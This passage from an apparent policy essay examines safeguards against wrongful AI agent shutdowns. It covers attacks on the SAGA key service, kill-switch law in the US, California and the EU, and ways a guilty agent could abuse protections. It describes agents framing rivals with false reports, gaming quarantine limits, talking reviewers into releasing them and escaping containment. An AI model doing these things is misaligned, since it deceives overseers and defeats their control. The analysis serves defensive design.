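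Faster procedures can also do harm more quickly. Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, as a documented case of automated decisions doing harm at scale without adequate legal control. Many of the debts did not exist, but recipients had to disprove them. An owner who lets accusations take effect automatically and leaves Agent 3's operator to refute them is building a similar scheme, though it harms a piece of software and that software's owner.

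### When the authority itself is compromised

Whoever controls the shutdown authority can cut off an agent without framing it. In SAGA, the registration system that Laws and colleagues attacked, an agent's owner deposits one-time keys with a central service, which gives one to each agent permitted to contact the owner's agent. An attacker who takes over part of this service could silently discard the owner's requests to add more keys for Agent 3. Once the old keys ran out, no new agent could contact Agent 3. The attacker could also falsify the service's permission checks to block contacts that the owner had allowed.

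Agent 3 would then be excluded without an accusation, a verdict or an order to appeal against. The exclusion can also outlast the attack, because SAGA allows each person only one account. If the attacker corrupts somebody's registration, that person may stay locked out even after a trustworthy service takes over.

Ordinary backup copies of the service do not solve this. SAGA suggests spreading the service over several machines so that it survives crashes, but that method assumes the remaining machines are honest. Tolerating dishonest machines usually requires about two-thirds of all the machines to agree, over several rounds of messages, which is why the fully protected version was so slow.

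Laws and colleagues also built a hybrid that uses the slow, protected machines only for the most privileged agents and faster ones for the rest. At best, it took twice as long to respond as the original system. A shutdown system could similarly divide its decisions by severity. One machine might be enough to impose an hour's quarantine, while deletion would need agreement among several machines with different administrators. Every restriction should also expire unless somebody renews it, so that an attacker who briefly controls the service can't exclude an agent indefinitely.

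### What the law provides

Lawmakers have focused far more on whether anyone can stop a dangerous AI system than on the risk of stopping the wrong one. None of the three main examples, from Washington, California and the European Union, deals with AI agents that accuse each other.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) goes furthest in specifying a procedure. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, according to House records. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual accounts, stop the model from producing output and shut it down completely.

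The bill contains something close to the five steps. The government would have to consider requiring measures matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability, suspending the system, or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. In an emergency, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to take proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, so a mistaken order would not destroy the model or the evidence.

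The secretary can issue an order only after determining that a serious incident has occurred, but the bill sets no standard of proof. Some triggers involve measurable harm, such as ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Another trigger requires no minimum harm, only that an AI system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitor. An accuser can easily allege a hidden intention, and a company would struggle to disprove it.

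The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while it waits. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A wrongly stopped system could therefore be offline for a week before its owner got a rejection. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue, but the bill offers no compensation. The government can also single out one account or pattern of use as a risk, yet the company's customers get only a notice, where practicable, and cannot appeal. If Agent 3 ran on a rented model and somebody framed it this way, the warehouse owner would depend on the model's developer to object.

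The bill also leaves room for impostors to issue fake orders. A company that defies an order faces penalties of up to $20 million a day, so it has a strong reason to obey quickly. The bill doesn't explain how to check that an order is genuine, though separate rules could.

The bill has not become law, and if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could win large majorities in both parties after the November elections, though the signs are less clear than for other measures. The president could veto such a bill, and an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

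California has not created a kill switch either. The executive order Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18 only told state agencies to report by November 16 on whether one was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which include a power to order immediate shutdowns in an emergency. The state would use this power when a company refuses to contain its system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators can propose bills starting December 7.

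The Californian proposal does more to prevent wrongful shutdowns than the federal bill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk of losing human control, to issue an emergency order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to block it temporarily. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order, and no other measure in these texts is as likely to reveal that a shutdown was a mistake.

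The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This requirement will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. A safe halt limits the damage from a mistaken stop, but the requirement doesn't cover how much evidence a stop needs or how to reverse one. The Act also guards against false accusations by generally requiring two people to separately confirm a remote face-recognition match before anyone acts on it. That rule protects the person identified, but an owner could voluntarily require the same confirmation before deleting an agent.

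### How a guilty agent could use these protections

Every protection for Agent 3 also protects Agent 8 when Agent 8 is accused. If an appeal suspended the restriction, a harmful agent would appeal every time and keep working. The American bill and the Californian proposal avoid this by keeping the order in force during an ordinary review, and owners should generally do the same. An innocent agent then loses some work, which is a much smaller loss than deletion.

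Quarantine can also fail, as OpenAI's test environment did in the Hugging Face incident. An agent that can still answer questions may persuade a reviewer to release it. If an accused agent is capable enough to break out, the owner should skip quarantine and suspend it with its state saved. An innocent agent then can't speak for itself, so its operator has to defend it using its records. Suspension is still reversible, and few emergencies require a stronger measure.

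Repeated quarantine is itself a denial of service. Suppose Agent 8 gets one report about Agent 3 accepted every three hours, and each report leads to an hour's quarantine. Agent 3 loses eight hours a day, even though no single quarantine looks serious and the verifier clears Agent 3 every time. Penalties for rejected reports help if Agent 8 files the reports itself, but not if it provokes odd behaviour in Agent 3 and lets honest agents report it.

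The owner could limit how long an agent may spend in quarantine each week and have a person review the case when the agent reaches that limit. The reviewer would look at all the week's reports together while the agent keeps the permissions that nobody has questioned. This is safer than simply ruling out further quarantine that week, because a guilty agent could provoke weak reports against itself on Monday, use up its allowance, and then misbehave without being quarantined until the next week. The reviewer might also notice if reports keep arriving just before the busiest shift or whenever Agent 8 is short of orders.
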